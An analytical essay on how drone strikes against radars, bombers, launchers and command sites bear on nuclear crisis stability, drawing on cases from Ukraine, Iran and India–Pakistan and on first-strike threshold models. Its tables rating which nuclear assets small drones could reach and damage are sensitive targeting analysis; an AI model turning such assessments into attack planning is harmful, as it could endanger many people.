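Acton, Li and Zhao warned in 2018 that entanglement is dangerous because the owner of a dual-use system may mistake a conventional attack on it for preparation for a nuclear first strike. Even if the owner doubts this, its forces now depend on fewer sensors. It may respond with threats or by raising its alert level, and in the worst case it may be quicker to believe a false alarm. Trinkunas and Lin, in their *Introduction*, think states are especially likely to misread attacks in this way in the first stages of a war.

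This can happen even if the attacker has no nuclear weapons, as long as the owner suspects that a nuclear-armed state is behind the attack or could exploit it. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, applied this reasoning to the strikes on Armavir and Orsk. Moscow already believed that Washington was directing Ukraine's choice of targets, so Russian leaders would at least have wondered whether the United States was behind the strikes. Acton did not think it was. He also did not think that two strikes had weakened the system very much, but he saw no reason for Russia to assume that Ukraine would stop at two. He called nuclear use disproportionate and unlikely, and thought it more plausible that Russia would issue threats or put its nuclear forces on higher alert to deter further attacks.

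The case supports the first part of this argument well. Kyiv gave a conventional reason for the strikes, Washington publicly disputed it, and specialists still disagree about what the Armavir radar could detect. If Ukraine's main ally could not see a military reason for the attack on Orsk, Russian officers are very unlikely to have found it obvious.

Russian suspicion of the United States also showed up in public. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about the strikes or even directed them. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was milder. He blamed the United States for failing to prevent the attacks and warned of an "asymmetrical response". (Acton wrote three days later that Moscow had said nothing, which he put down to embarrassment.)

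There is no public evidence that the attacks on the radars changed Russian nuclear behaviour. Russia held exercises with its short-range nuclear weapons in May, but it had announced and begun them before the Armavir strike. There is also no public sign that it raised its alert level in response to the attacks. Outsiders would not necessarily know if it had, and they know even less about what was said in private.

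Acton's contrast between radars and ordinary military targets also helps explain the different reaction to Spiderweb a year later, since Russia could see why Ukraine would want to destroy bombers such as the Tu-95. After that attack, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Russia had turned its bombers into conventional weapons by using them in Syria and Ukraine, which made them legitimate targets. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had made the same distinction in 2024. In *Ukraine attack on Russian early warning radar a big deal*, a news report republished by the British campaign group Salisbury CND, he called the Armavir strike unwise and said bombers were different because Russia used them to attack Ukraine.

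### Radar strikes since 2024

Ukraine does not appear to have attacked a Russian missile-warning radar again. Drones returned to Orsk in October and November 2025, but they struck an oil facility. Kyiv has not given a reason, but American pressure may have persuaded it to leave the radars alone, or it may have decided that they were not worth the drones.

Ukraine has hit many air-defence radars. In April 2026 a Ukrainian brigade said it had destroyed a Nebo-M about 100 kilometres inside Russia. On 13 November Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) reported hits on three radars protecting the port of Ust-Luga, near St Petersburg. The missile-warning radar at Lekhtusi is in the same region, but no published account lists it among the targets. These strikes have a clear conventional motive. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone and Cruise Missile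 Bombardment of Russia Is Accelerating* found that destroying radars and missile launchers had probably helped later drones reach an oil refinery at Novorossiysk.

The two kinds of radar overlap somewhat. The Insider's *Ukrainian military reports strikes on Mi-28 and Mi-17 helicopters in Voronezh Region* (2026) says the Nebo-M can detect ballistic targets up to about 1,500 kilometres away, as well as aircraft. But it is a mobile radar built for regional air defence, Russia has others, and Ukraine has an obvious reason to attack it.

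Communications sites are harder to classify. In June 2026 Ukraine struck the satellite communications centre at Dubna, near Moscow, and its General Staff claimed a hit on another in the Vladimir region, according to PBS's *Ukraine's latest long-range strikes on Russia hit a major natural gas plant*. Meduza's *Ukrainian forces strike space communications center outside Moscow* (2026) reports that Dubna's operator confirmed a mass drone attack but said broadcasting and communications had continued. Four days later Ukraine hit a satellite centre belonging to the Russian General Staff's main communications hub. Nasha Niva's *AFU struck the Russian army's Space Communication Center near Moscow* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that the strike damaged the main technical building and destroyed some antennas.

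None of these accounts describes the centres as having a nuclear role. But a general staff's main communications hub might carry both conventional and nuclear traffic, and outsiders cannot check. By Acton's reasoning, these strikes could be more dangerous than another strike at Orsk, because the attacker and foreign analysts may not know which communications the strikes cut off.

### An American-made radar in Qatar

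In 2024 Acton asked American officials to imagine how they would react to an attack on one of their own missile-warning radars. He pointed out that the first Trump administration had warned that it might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. Less than two years later, Iran's actions partly tested how the United States would react.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with the United States, Iran struck a large American-made warning radar in Qatar and claimed to have destroyed it. Satellite images in The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) confirm damage to at least one of the radar's three faces and show signs of a possible fire. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had used a missile, but according to various assessments cited by Ynetnews, the weapon was probably a one-way drone. Photographs taken from the ground, which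 surfaced in April, suggested more extensive damage than the satellite images had, though The Aviationist (2026) cautioned that they did not show whether the radar still worked.

Iran attacked other American sensors. It apparently destroyed a missile-defence radar in Jordan and, according to The Space Review, wrecked satellite terminals at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. In late March an E-3, the American counterpart of the A-50, was reported damaged at a base in Saudi Arabia.

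The conventional purpose was easy to see, since Iran was firing missiles across the Gulf and these systems helped to intercept them. The United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of how it would react to a Russian or Chinese attack on a warning radar, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and so could not have been preparing a nuclear first strike. But it suggests that the attacker's identity matters at least as much as which radar it hits. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons either when it attacked Russian radars, but Moscow suspected that a nuclear power was backing it. Washington had no comparable grounds for thinking that the strike in Qatar was the start of a Russian attack.

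### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel used hidden drones to open a much larger air campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, twelve days after Spiderweb. Israeli officials said that Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, had smuggled the equipment into Iran and set up a drone base near Tehran well in advance. On the night of the attack, those drones struck ballistic-missile launchers. Other weapons, which agents had placed near air-defence batteries or mounted on vehicles, attacked the defences. More than 200 Israeli aircraft then bombed nuclear sites, missile bases and the homes of senior commanders.

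The Israeli and Iranian governments agree that some of the drones were launched from inside Iran. Mossad released video of its operatives and of strikes on what appear to be launchers and air-defence equipment, and Iranian authorities said that they had found drone workshops and loaded vehicles and had arrested suspects. Information about how many drones Israel used, how they were guided and how much they achieved comes mainly from what Israeli officials have chosen to disclose. Israel said it lost no crewed aircraft in twelve days of bombing, but the drones were only part of the reason. Israel had already bombed several of Iran's best air-defence batteries in October 2024, and its aircraft kept attacking air defences throughout the campaign.

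Iran had no nuclear weapons. International inspectors had reported that it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons, but the head of American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, said it was acting to stop Iran from getting them. The case therefore gives no evidence about how a nuclear-armed state would respond to drones launched from its own territory against its defences.

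The Iranian case does bear on Acton's argument in another way. An Iranian officer who concluded in the first minutes of 13 June 2025 that Israel was trying to disarm the country would have been right, because it was trying to destroy the missiles Iran could retaliate with and kill the people who would give the order. A defender whose radars fail under drone attack cannot tell from the radars alone whether the attacker is trying to disarm it, as Israel was in 2025, or not, as in Russia's case in 2024. The attack on Iran gives defenders a recent reason to fear a disarming attack.

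### India, Pakistan and Nur Khan

In May 2025 Indian drones attacked the air defences of Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. India had bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-held Kashmir. The next day India said it had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and had knocked out one at Lahore. It called this a response in kind to Pakistani drones and missiles aimed at Indian military sites the night before. Pakistan denied launching them. It said it had shot down 25 Indian drones, a number that later rose, and that one drone had partly hit a military target near Lahore and wounded four soldiers.

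India and Pakistan both confirm that Indian drones flew deep into Pakistan and that at least one reached a military target near Lahore. They disagree over what it did there, and the number of radars the drones disabled is also disputed.

Pakistan identified the drones as Harops, Israeli-made aircraft that circle until an operator selects a target on the camera image, then dive into it. The Harpy, an older related drone, has homed in on radar signals since the 1990s without an operator choosing the particular radar and without the kind of image recognition that Ukrainian firms are now training. A radar can escape a Harpy by switching off, but it then gives no warning, so the drone can put it out of use temporarily without hitting it.

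In the early hours of 10 May India attacked several Pakistani air bases. It used missiles rather than drones to hit one of them, Nur Khan, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, and later satellite images show damage there. The base houses transport and tanker aircraft, which made it a reasonable conventional target. According to American press reports, it is also little more than a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

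There is no evidence that India meant to threaten Pakistan's nuclear command. Indian officials described the strikes as conventional retaliation against military targets, and an Indian air marshal denied hitting Kirana Hills, which analysts have long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The interpretation of the strikes as a threat to the nuclear command came largely from Washington. A former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was of losing its nuclear command authority, and that the strike on Nur Khan could have looked like a warning that India could make that happen.

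Pakistan's military said that morning that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. The two countries stopped fighting that afternoon. The announcement may have been a deliberate nuclear signal, or the contradiction may have come from confusion within the government.

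This is a better test of entanglement than Armavir, because attacker and defender both had nuclear weapons and the defender had just lost some confidence in its air defences. From Rawalpindi, attacks on radars followed two days later by missile strikes beside the nuclear headquarters would have looked roughly like the start of a disarming strike. In July Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He was arguing that India had behaved recklessly, and Pakistan has released nothing to confirm the figure. But a missile could cross the border and reach Rawalpindi within a few minutes, so officers there would not have had much longer.

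## How much of a nuclear force drones could destroy

Small drones threaten some nuclear forces far more than others. An officer who suspects a disarming strike, as officers in Rawalpindi might have in May 2025, needs to know how much of their country's nuclear force could survive it.

| Target | Could an attacker find it? | Could a small drone reach it? | Could the drone do serious damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
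| Bomber in the open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bomber in a solid shelter | The base, but perhaps not the aircraft | Not while the shelter is shut | Unlikely |
| Missile in a silo | Yes | Only the surface | Not to the missile |
| Mobile launcher in garrison | Yes | Yes, if it is outdoors | Probably |
| Mobile launcher in the field | Only with very recent information | Only from close by | Probably |
| Submarine in port | Yes | Yes | Perhaps enough to need repairs |
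| Submarine on patrol | Very rarely | No | No |
| Warhead store | Usually | Only the surface | Not to the warheads |
| Command post | Sometimes | Only the surface, if it is a bunker | To aerials, vehicles and aircraft |

### Bombers, silos and launchers

Bombers parked outdoors are the easiest target, and Russia has few places to base them. Only about a quarter of its roughly 100 military airfields have runways long enough for them. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, counts four that are suitable as permanent bases for heavy bombers.

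But destroying a bomber does not destroy its nuclear weapons, which are normally in storage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia keeps about 200 bomber weapons at Engels and Ukrainka and the rest in central stores. It does not list Belaya or Olenya, where bombers burned in June 2025, as storage sites for these weapons. The same team's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* lists Barksdale as a base where the United States plans to add nuclear storage. The drones over Barksdale in March 2026 therefore probably flew over nuclear-capable bombers but no nuclear weapons.

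A missile silo is easy to find, but a small drone can do very little to it. The missile sits underground beneath a heavy door built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and the drone carries at most a few kilograms of explosive. Silos are therefore a much less plausible target for small drones than bombers or submarines in port, although Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, named all three when she warned of Spiderweb-style attacks. Liang reports that Russian contractors were still putting blueprints of silos and bunkers on a public procurement website in September 2024, but detailed plans would not make small drones much more effective against silos. Large, accurate conventional missiles are a more serious threat. Russian officials have long worried about American ones, but Snyder (2025) writes that the question has lacked a technical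 basis for analysis.

Silos are about the best protection available on land for missiles against smuggled drones. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* notes, in discussing China, that they protect missiles poorly from a nuclear first strike because the attacker knows where to aim. China is adding 350 silos, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded about 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

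Road-mobile launchers are much easier to damage. Russia has 198, which carry about 558 warheads, nearly a third of all those it deploys, according to the force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). When in garrison, the launchers are at known locations. Kristensen and colleagues found in satellite images that construction delays had left entire brigades on temporary concrete tarmacs and some support vehicles in the open under camouflage nets. These garrisons may be the most important part of Russia's nuclear force that small drones could seriously damage.

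An attacker would have to raid many garrisons to destroy a large share of Russia's mobile launchers. Russia has 22 regiments of nine launchers each. Most launchers carry three warheads, so destroying a regiment would remove about 27 warheads, or 1.5 per cent of Russia's deployed total. Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing attacks on five air bases and destroyed bombers at two of them. To hit a launcher that has left its garrison, an attacker also needs a location no more than a few minutes old and a drone nearby.

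### Submarines, warhead stores and command posts

A small drone would be very unlikely to sink a submarine in port, because the hull is thick steel built to withstand deep-water pressure. But it might do enough damage outside the hull to keep the boat from sailing for some time. Fabian Hoffmann argued in Missile Matters that destroying even one docked missile submarine could be a major blow to Russia's deterrent. Each boat in service has 16 missiles with about four warheads apiece, or about 64 warheads in all. Hoffmann's example was a boat undergoing maintenance, which might have no missiles aboard, so its loss would weaken the deterrent only from the time the boat was due back on patrol. Russia has reportedly put up anti-drone nets at Rybachy, its submarine base on the Pacific.

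The United States has only two bases for its missile submarines, but 8 to 10 submarines are usually at sea, where aerial drones cannot reach them. Each carries about 90 warheads, so if an attacker disabled every submarine at both bases, those at sea would still have about 720 to 900 warheads.

Warhead stores are mostly bunkers, which small drones cannot penetrate. But drones could delay the vehicles that take warheads to their launchers. That would matter most to a country such as China, which keeps most of its warheads separate from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, perhaps 34 of them with operational forces.

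Command bunkers are well protected, but the aerials, aircraft and vehicles that send out orders are not. Russia has a backup called Sirena-M, a missile that carries no warhead and is thought to transmit launch codes. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* repeats a Ukrainian assessment that Spiderweb damaged aircraft used for nuclear command and control. This may refer to the A-50 radar planes, since the types Ukraine said it had hit include no dedicated nuclear command aircraft.

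### Russia without its bombers

The estimates below come from 2026 editions of the Nuclear Notebook, a series by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The American figures exclude about 100 bombs in Europe. The Chinese figures, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), count warheads assigned to each kind of launcher, most of which are in storage.

| Country | On land-based missiles | On submarines | For bombers | Total | Left without the bombers |
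|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 892 | 704 | about 200 | 1,796 | 1,596 (89%) |
| United States | 400 | 970 | 300 | 1,670 | 1,370 (82%) |
| China | 509 | 72 | 20 | 601 | 581 (97%) |

A surprise attack that destroyed a third of Russia's 60 heavy bombers would destroy 20 aircraft, nearly three times as many heavy bombers as Ukraine destroyed in June 2025. If the 200 bomber weapons were divided evenly among the aircraft, Russia would lose 67 deliverable warheads and have 1,729 left.

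Even that probably overstates the loss. The weapons would still be in their bunkers, and the 40 surviving bombers could collect them. An operational Russian bomber can carry about 11 nuclear cruise missiles on average, so 19 aircraft could carry all 200. Losing a third of the bombers might therefore slow Russia and reduce its flexibility without reducing the number of warheads it could deliver. If Russia lost every bomber, it would have no way to carry the 200 weapons but would still have 1,596 warheads on its missiles.

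The table below continues the example with two further losses, well beyond anything small drones have achieved. It assumes that two Russian missile submarines are at sea.

| What the attack destroys | Deliverable warheads left | Share of the original force |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the bombers | 1,729 to 1,796 | 96 to 100% |
| All the bombers | 1,596 | 89% |
| All the bombers and every submarine in port | 1,020 | 57% |
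| All of those and every mobile missile | 462 | 26% |

Even in the last row, Russia would have 334 warheads in silos and 128 at sea, most of them several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. To use them, Russia would still have to get launch orders through and get the warheads past any missile defences, two of the hurdles Wohlstetter lists.

The bombers account for a larger share of Russia's strategic warheads if the count includes weapons in central storage. Russia has assigned them about 586 of its 2,606 strategic warheads, or 22 per cent. That is the better figure for a long crisis, when Russia would have days to bring weapons out of storage, but not for a sudden attack.

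These numbers support the analysts who thought that Spiderweb had barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate. Pavel Podvig told Meduza that the attack had not endangered that ability, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. Hoffmann thought it unlikely that Moscow saw its second-strike capability as threatened. He estimated that bombers would account for about 11 per cent of the warheads Russia would use in a major nuclear war, which matches 200 out of 1,796.

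CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* treats the losses as more serious than Podvig and Hoffmann do. It compares the loss of 11 or more bombers with a nuclear bomber force of about 65 and calls this a substantial challenge for the air leg, but only seven of the bombers destroyed belonged to that force. It also describes bombers as the smallest part of Russia's triad, so the disagreement is mostly about the damage to the bomber force.

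### Smaller forces and combined attacks

Podvig's and Hoffmann's reassurance applies to Russia, which has a very large arsenal on several kinds of launcher. Britain has four missile submarines, all based at Faslane in Scotland, and keeps at least one at sea. If drones disabled the boats in port, the one on patrol could still retaliate with perhaps 40 warheads, Britain's last published limit per submarine. But no other boat could relieve it when its food ran out, so the damage at Faslane could matter more after a few months than on the first day.

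Pakistan has no ballistic-missile submarines and relies mainly on aircraft and road-mobile missiles, both of which small drones can damage. It also has far fewer warheads than Russia, so each launcher lost is a larger share of its force. An attacker would still have to find the launchers, and Pakistan could move them out of their garrisons in a crisis.

Drones would also do more harm as part of a larger attack. They might hit radars, interceptors and parked bombers while nuclear missiles destroyed the silos. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb Has Implications for Golden Dome*, an executive at the defence company Leidos says smuggled drones could attack a country's missile-defence weapons. A 2025 thesis by Captain Connor Bergin, summarised in Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, lists drone swarms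 among several dangers to bombers and missile submarines, including AI-enabled targeting, constant surveillance and hypersonic weapons.

An attacker would have difficulty timing drone strikes to support a missile attack. Drones that struck half an hour before the missiles arrived would alert the victim, and Russian missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. If the drones and missiles struck at the same moment, the drones would do little to help the missiles get through. A nuclear-armed attacker might still want to use drones, but it would lose some surprise by doing so.

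### Using AI to find hidden missiles

Large nuclear forces survive mainly because mobile launchers and submarines can hide. AI could help an attacker search for them by analyzing far more satellite images, underwater recordings and intercepted radio signals than human analysts could. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that AI, drones and data analysis were already making mobile missiles easier to destroy.

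Hiding nuclear forces was never as safe as many strategists assumed. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, conclude that the United States had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, well before today's AI. Most analysts had badly underrated those efforts. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a capability doesn't exist just because no country has announced it.

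Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, goes much further. A successful nuclear first strike would have to:

- arrive before the victim could launch on warning;
- find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers;
- destroy the silos;
- stop any missiles that survived;
- overcome the attacker's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented this so far. He argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country well ahead in AI could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and he argues that its rivals could not build countermeasures fast enough. His argument is about a superpower's nuclear attack rather than drones hidden in lorries,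 though the same searches could supply targets for either.

His cost figures support a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, building and launching the rockets would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of current spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut building and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

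Pimpale expects some of this because many parts are expensive mainly due to engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. That is a good reason to expect cheaper satellites, but it does not show that assembly and launch would become cheap too. One of his illustrations assumes an even larger saving, with the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold drop, the interceptor would still cost as much as the $1 million missile it was meant to stop.

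Physics is a bigger obstacle to finding submarines. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so a radar satellite has to look for a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale says this works in certain conditions. A missile submarine on patrol usually moves slowly and deep, which leaves little wake, and ordinary waves can hide it.

Lasers do penetrate water, but the light fades quickly. The fraction that gets down to a depth d and back is roughly

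e^(−2kd)

where k measures how fast the water dims the light. In clear ocean water k is about 0.05 per metre. At 40 metres nearly 2 per cent of the light makes the round trip. At 200 metres, the depth Pimpale mentions, the figure is about two billionths, even before allowing for light that scatters or misses the satellite. On the same formula, doubling the laser's power adds only about seven metres of depth. Software that could pick out a signal a hundred times fainter would add about 46. NASA's ICESat-2 satellite, whose laser was designed mainly to measure ice, has mapped the seabed to about 40 metres in very clear water. Clouds block the laser altogether.

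Pimpale accepts that satellites would sight submarines only occasionally and relies on underwater drones to follow them between sightings. AI could plausibly make such drones much more independent, but they would still need enough energy to keep up with a nuclear submarine for weeks. They would also have trouble reporting what they found, because ordinary radio hardly works under water. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council explains that long-range missiles let submarines patrol 200 to 500 miles from their own coast, so the drones might have to operate in defended waters. Submarines are also getting quieter. The next American class will replace noisy mechanical gears with an electric motor.

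His argument is stronger for mobile launchers, because radar satellites can detect vehicles at night and through cloud. Their usefulness depends on how often they pass over. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after it was last seen, but only 35 square kilometres after five minutes. The search area is smaller if the launcher keeps to roads, but forests, tunnels and decoys make it harder to find. The launcher can also keep moving after the attacker fires, and could drive 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile.

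Past hunts for mobile launchers have had mixed results. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed launcher kill. In June 2025 Israel, with aircraft over Iran and far better sensors, destroyed many launchers, but Iran was still firing missiles on the last day of the war. Both hunts covered much less ground than Russia's missile divisions can use. The first satellite in the American radar constellation that Pimpale cites is not due to launch until 2028. No one has publicly shown that AI can track all of a country's mobile missiles, or a missile submarine on patrol.

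An attacker would also need to find nearly all the hidden missiles at the same time. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the requirement at almost all of an enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines. Suppose an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of knowing where each of eight American submarines was at any given moment. It would know where all eight were only 43 per cent of the time, and a single submarine it missed would carry about 90 warheads.

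## When fear of surprise makes striking first attractive

A government that believes an enemy could destroy much of its nuclear force has good reason to attack first only if doing so would spare the country some damage and an enemy attack seems likely enough to justify starting a war that might otherwise never happen. Around 1960, strategists combined these two conditions in one formula, which helps show where drones add to the danger.

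### The threshold

Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S the loss it expects if the enemy strikes first, and q its estimate of the probability that the enemy will strike. Assume for now that the state loses nothing if both sides wait. The expected loss from waiting is then q × S, while striking first costs F whatever the enemy was planning. Striking first looks better when

q > F/S

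In an invented example, a government would lose 100 if it were struck first. If the enemy could still retaliate strongly after a surprise attack, the government might lose 90 by striking first. The threshold is 0.9, so it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. If striking first would cut the loss to 60, the threshold falls to 0.6.

The formula is a special case of what Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the "critical risk". Ellsberg also included the loss, P, that a state suffers even if neither side launches an all-out attack, which makes the threshold (F − P)/(S − P). Suppose the state is losing a conventional war and P is 20. The threshold of 0.9 falls only to 0.875, but the threshold of 0.6 falls to 0.5. If P reached F, the state would have a reason to strike even if it expected no attack.

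Ellsberg worried about low thresholds because every warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack. A government with a threshold of 0.9 can ignore most of them. He also showed that adding weapons can lower an enemy's threshold, using the example of a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would hardly raise the Soviet F. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first, so they would raise the Soviet S. If S rose from 100 to 120 while F stayed at 90, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. Bombers parked in the open are the same kind of weapon, since they are dangerous once they take off and easy to destroy before that.

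### How one side's fear raises the other's

Each government's q depends partly on how frightened it thinks the other is. Schelling tested whether this fear can feed on itself, starting with two governments that calculate perfectly, and found that it does not build up by degrees between them. Each has some fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by accident, and both know these chances. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and both attacking 0. With these values, attacking makes sense only if the other side's chance of attacking exceeds 50 per cent. If each government's chance of attacking for no good reason is 20 per cent, both wait, and since each can see that the other will wait, their fear grows no further. If it is 80 per cent, both attack.

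Fear of surprise attack can build up if governments respond to it by becoming a little more likely to attack. In Schelling's example, a worried government with an imperfect warning system may tell its officers to accept weaker evidence of an attack. They will then miss fewer real attacks but be more likely to start a war over a false alarm. The other government sees this, has more to fear, and relaxes its own standard of evidence. Schelling found that the process settles down only if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, come to less than one.

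Suppose each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Both end up at 4 per cent. If each adds nine tenths instead, both end up at 20 per cent. That is still far below a 60 per cent threshold for striking first, which they would reach only if each added almost 97 per cent of the other's chance. But a 20 per cent chance of each side starting a nuclear war by mistake would be terrible even if no leader decided that striking first was wise. Unexplained drones over a bomber base could lead a government to accept weaker evidence of an attack.

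The Soviet Union once tried to estimate something like q by computer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, and links it to the 1983 scare, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. American officers could in turn have misread the Soviet response.

### Kent and Thaler's index

In 1989 Glenn Kent, a retired American general, and David Thaler published an index at RAND that combines the two sides' incentives to strike first in one number. Kent explained it in his memoir, RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense*. He thought deterrence theory was wrong to compare striking first with peace, because leaders in a crisis might instead compare it with waiting and being hit. In his account, the expected loss from waiting is the loss from going second multiplied by the probability of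 having to.

The index measures each side's cost in a nuclear war as

C = D(own) + λ × (1 − D(enemy))

where D is the share destroyed of what a country values, including its people, war industry and leadership. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict. Kent gave it less weight and set λ at 0.3. If both sides lost 70 per cent, each would have a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index is then

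(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

where C₁ is the cost of striking first and C₂ the cost of going second. It runs from 0, the least stable, to 1, when neither side can reduce its cost by striking first.

Each ratio is one side's threshold, F/S, so the index is the product of the two thresholds. Two thresholds of 0.9 give 0.81, and two of 0.6 give 0.36. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.4 also give 0.36, although one side then has a much stronger reason to strike than the other. Kent normally used the index to compare possible forces and did not treat its value as a measure of how safe the world was.

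He and his colleagues found that American and Soviet forces were fairly stable even at everyday levels of alert. More surprisingly, they concluded that sending submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons in a crisis is stabilising, because it leaves the enemy less to gain from a surprise attack. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) warned that arms cuts alone could reduce stability, because the type of weapon and how it is based matter more than the total number. Kent's team even found that some cheating on arms treaties could be stabilising, because an enemy cannot target missiles that it knows exist but cannot locate, though they decided not to emphasise that result.

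Kent called this "first-strike stability" and treated it as only one part of crisis stability. Stress on leaders, wrong information and misjudged intentions can also push a crisis towards war, and he did not think anyone could quantify them. A raid by small drones on a large nuclear power probably does more to confuse its leaders than to change the index of first-strike stability.

### What drones change

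A nuclear attacker would begin with the targets whose destruction would prevent the most retaliation per weapon. Kent listed missile submarines in port first, then bombers on the ground, missiles in silos, and finally the areas where submarines patrol. Small drones can reach the first two kinds of target. But a major nuclear power can already destroy both with missiles, so drones would not lower its F by much. They would help mainly against bombers on alert, which might escape missiles but not drones launched nearby.

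Suppose, generously, that drones could destroy far more than they have so far. Kent's RAND memoir reports that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 per cent of what the United States valued, and that each additional weapon would do less damage than the one before. A simple curve with that property is

D = 1 − e^(−w/1,243)

where w is the number of warheads used in retaliation. The table applies it to an American first strike on Russia, using the surviving-warhead totals worked out earlier. It counts only damage to the United States and assumes that Russia would otherwise use all 1,796 ready warheads against American cities and industry. The curve and the assumptions are illustrative.

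| What Russia loses before it can retaliate | Damage to the United States | American threshold, F/S |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 1.00 |
| All its bombers | 72% | 0.95 |
| Its bombers and every submarine in port | 56% | 0.73 |
| All of those and every mobile missile | 31% | 0.41 |

Even if every Russian bomber were destroyed, American leaders would still have to be about 95 per cent sure that Russia was going to attack before striking first made sense. The last two rows are worse, but they require an enormous raid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly lists next-generation drones among weapons that could give a state sweeping advantages without cancelling an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and treats AI that could locate submarines and mobile launchers as a separate and graver danger. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, together with space sensors,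 phone hacking and drones, already makes it possible to track and destroy such targets. If he is right, the last row is more feasible than it looks, but no country has publicly shown that it can do this to an entire nuclear force.

Small forces are much more sensitive to losses because they run short of weapons for the most valuable targets sooner. On the same curve, losing half of Russia's ready warheads would lower an attacker's threshold to 0.67, while losing half of a 100-warhead force would lower it to 0.51. Canavan, in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, found that stability also improves as states put fewer warheads on each missile, because an attacker then gains less from each missile it destroys. The same reasoning applies to other concentrated targets, such as a crowded bomber base or a docked submarine.

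These ratios don't account for the absolute scale of the damage, though. Fifty warheads might destroy most of a country's largest cities, and few leaders would find that acceptable just because a hundred would have been twice as bad. The threshold for attacking a small force is therefore probably higher than the calculation suggests.

Losing a warning system destroys no warheads, but a state without its radars may be unable to get its bombers into the air before missiles land, which lowers the attacker's F. The state also has worse evidence for estimating q and may overestimate it.

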